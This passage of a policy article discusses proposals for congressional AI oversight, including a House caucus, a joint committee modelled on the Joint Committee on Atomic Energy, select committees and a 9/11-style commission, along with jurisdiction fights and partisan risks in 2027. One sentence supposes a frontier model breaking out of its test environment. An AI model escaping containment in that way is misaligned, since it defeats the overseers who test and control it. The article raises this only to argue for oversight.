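The caucus, including its three chairs, began with 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans. Its members include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, Jay Obernolte, who wants to limit state AI laws, and Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047. Members with such different aims can share information more easily than they can agree on a bill. House caucuses have no budget of their own, no power to demand documents and no formal role in legislation, and members must register them again in each new Congress.

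Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a much stronger body. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she proposed a joint House-Senate committee in December, along with her call for a pause. Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry," although a committee cannot pass laws itself and can only send bills to the House and Senate for a vote.

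Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each house. It controlled nearly all legislation on nuclear power and weapons, and because it could send the same bill to both houses, the House and Senate had fewer differences to negotiate. Its members became experts, but they also became champions of nuclear power, and critics said they were too close to the agency they supervised. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after 31 years, a good record by Patashnik's standards. A joint committee on AI could become just as attached to AI companies.

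In a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested a select committee, a temporary Senate panel devoted to one subject (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan version in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a panel with members of both houses to address AI that automates AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

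Any new committee with real power would take that power from existing ones. The Senate's Commerce, Judiciary and Banking committees all handle parts of AI policy, and their leaders have reason to resist. Tim Scott, for example, could hold up the chip bills in 2026 because his Banking Committee oversees export controls. Hickenlooper seems to have expected this objection, since he promised his committee would "complement" the others.

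Congress faced the same problem in 2007, when House Democrats created a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings but not write bills. John Dingell, the Democrat whose committee handled energy, said such panels were as useful as feathers on a fish. Republicans closed the select committee after they won the House in 2010.

Existing chairs also have a substantive argument against a general AI committee. AI affects banking, medicine and weapons differently, and a committee that knows banking may write better rules for AI in lending than a general AI committee would. That argument is weaker for frontier models, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is equally dangerous whichever industry uses it.

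In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes starting instead with a commission of public officials and private experts. She cites the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks as a way to reach agreement quickly after a new threat. That commission threatened no committee's jurisdiction, but it took about 20 months to report. Congressional committees also kept most of their jurisdiction over homeland security, even though the commission urged Congress to combine its scattered oversight.

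### Democratic control in 2027

Democratic control should speed up the early stages of regulation. The party's leaders will choose which bills reach the floor, and its committee chairs can hold hearings and summon company executives. Some Democrats also see AI as a way to win votes. In his letter, Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and said a select committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." Slotkin told *Time* that Republicans "had their shot" and did nothing.

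Language like that could make AI safety a party issue. Patashnik cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that later Congresses are more likely to repeal a law passed by one party than one with support from both, even if the two laws received the same number of votes. He also warned that once a policy becomes known as Democratic, Republicans find it hard to support, even if they once liked it. Hatz and colleagues note that on polarized issues people tend to adopt the views of their party's leaders. The agreement among voters may therefore depend on politicians continuing to agree.

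Democrats can't pass an AI law on their own in 2027. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump. Any law that passes will have support from both parties, which improves its chances of lasting.

The greater risk is that no law passes because each party would rather campaign on the issue than share credit for solving it. Democrats might write a bill too strict for any Republican to support, then blame Trump when it fails. Republicans who joined the caucus might leave to avoid defying him. The caucus has a Republican chair and several Republican members who have sponsored AI bills, so it is a better place to find the votes a bill still needs than a committee that Democrats create to improve their image.

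Companies could start adapting before Congress votes. In Newsweek, Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert who used to work for Walmart, advised AI leaders to expect some action on safety and build up their internal controls now. Companies that do so will already have paid part of the cost of complying when a bill reaches the floor, so they will have less reason to fight it.
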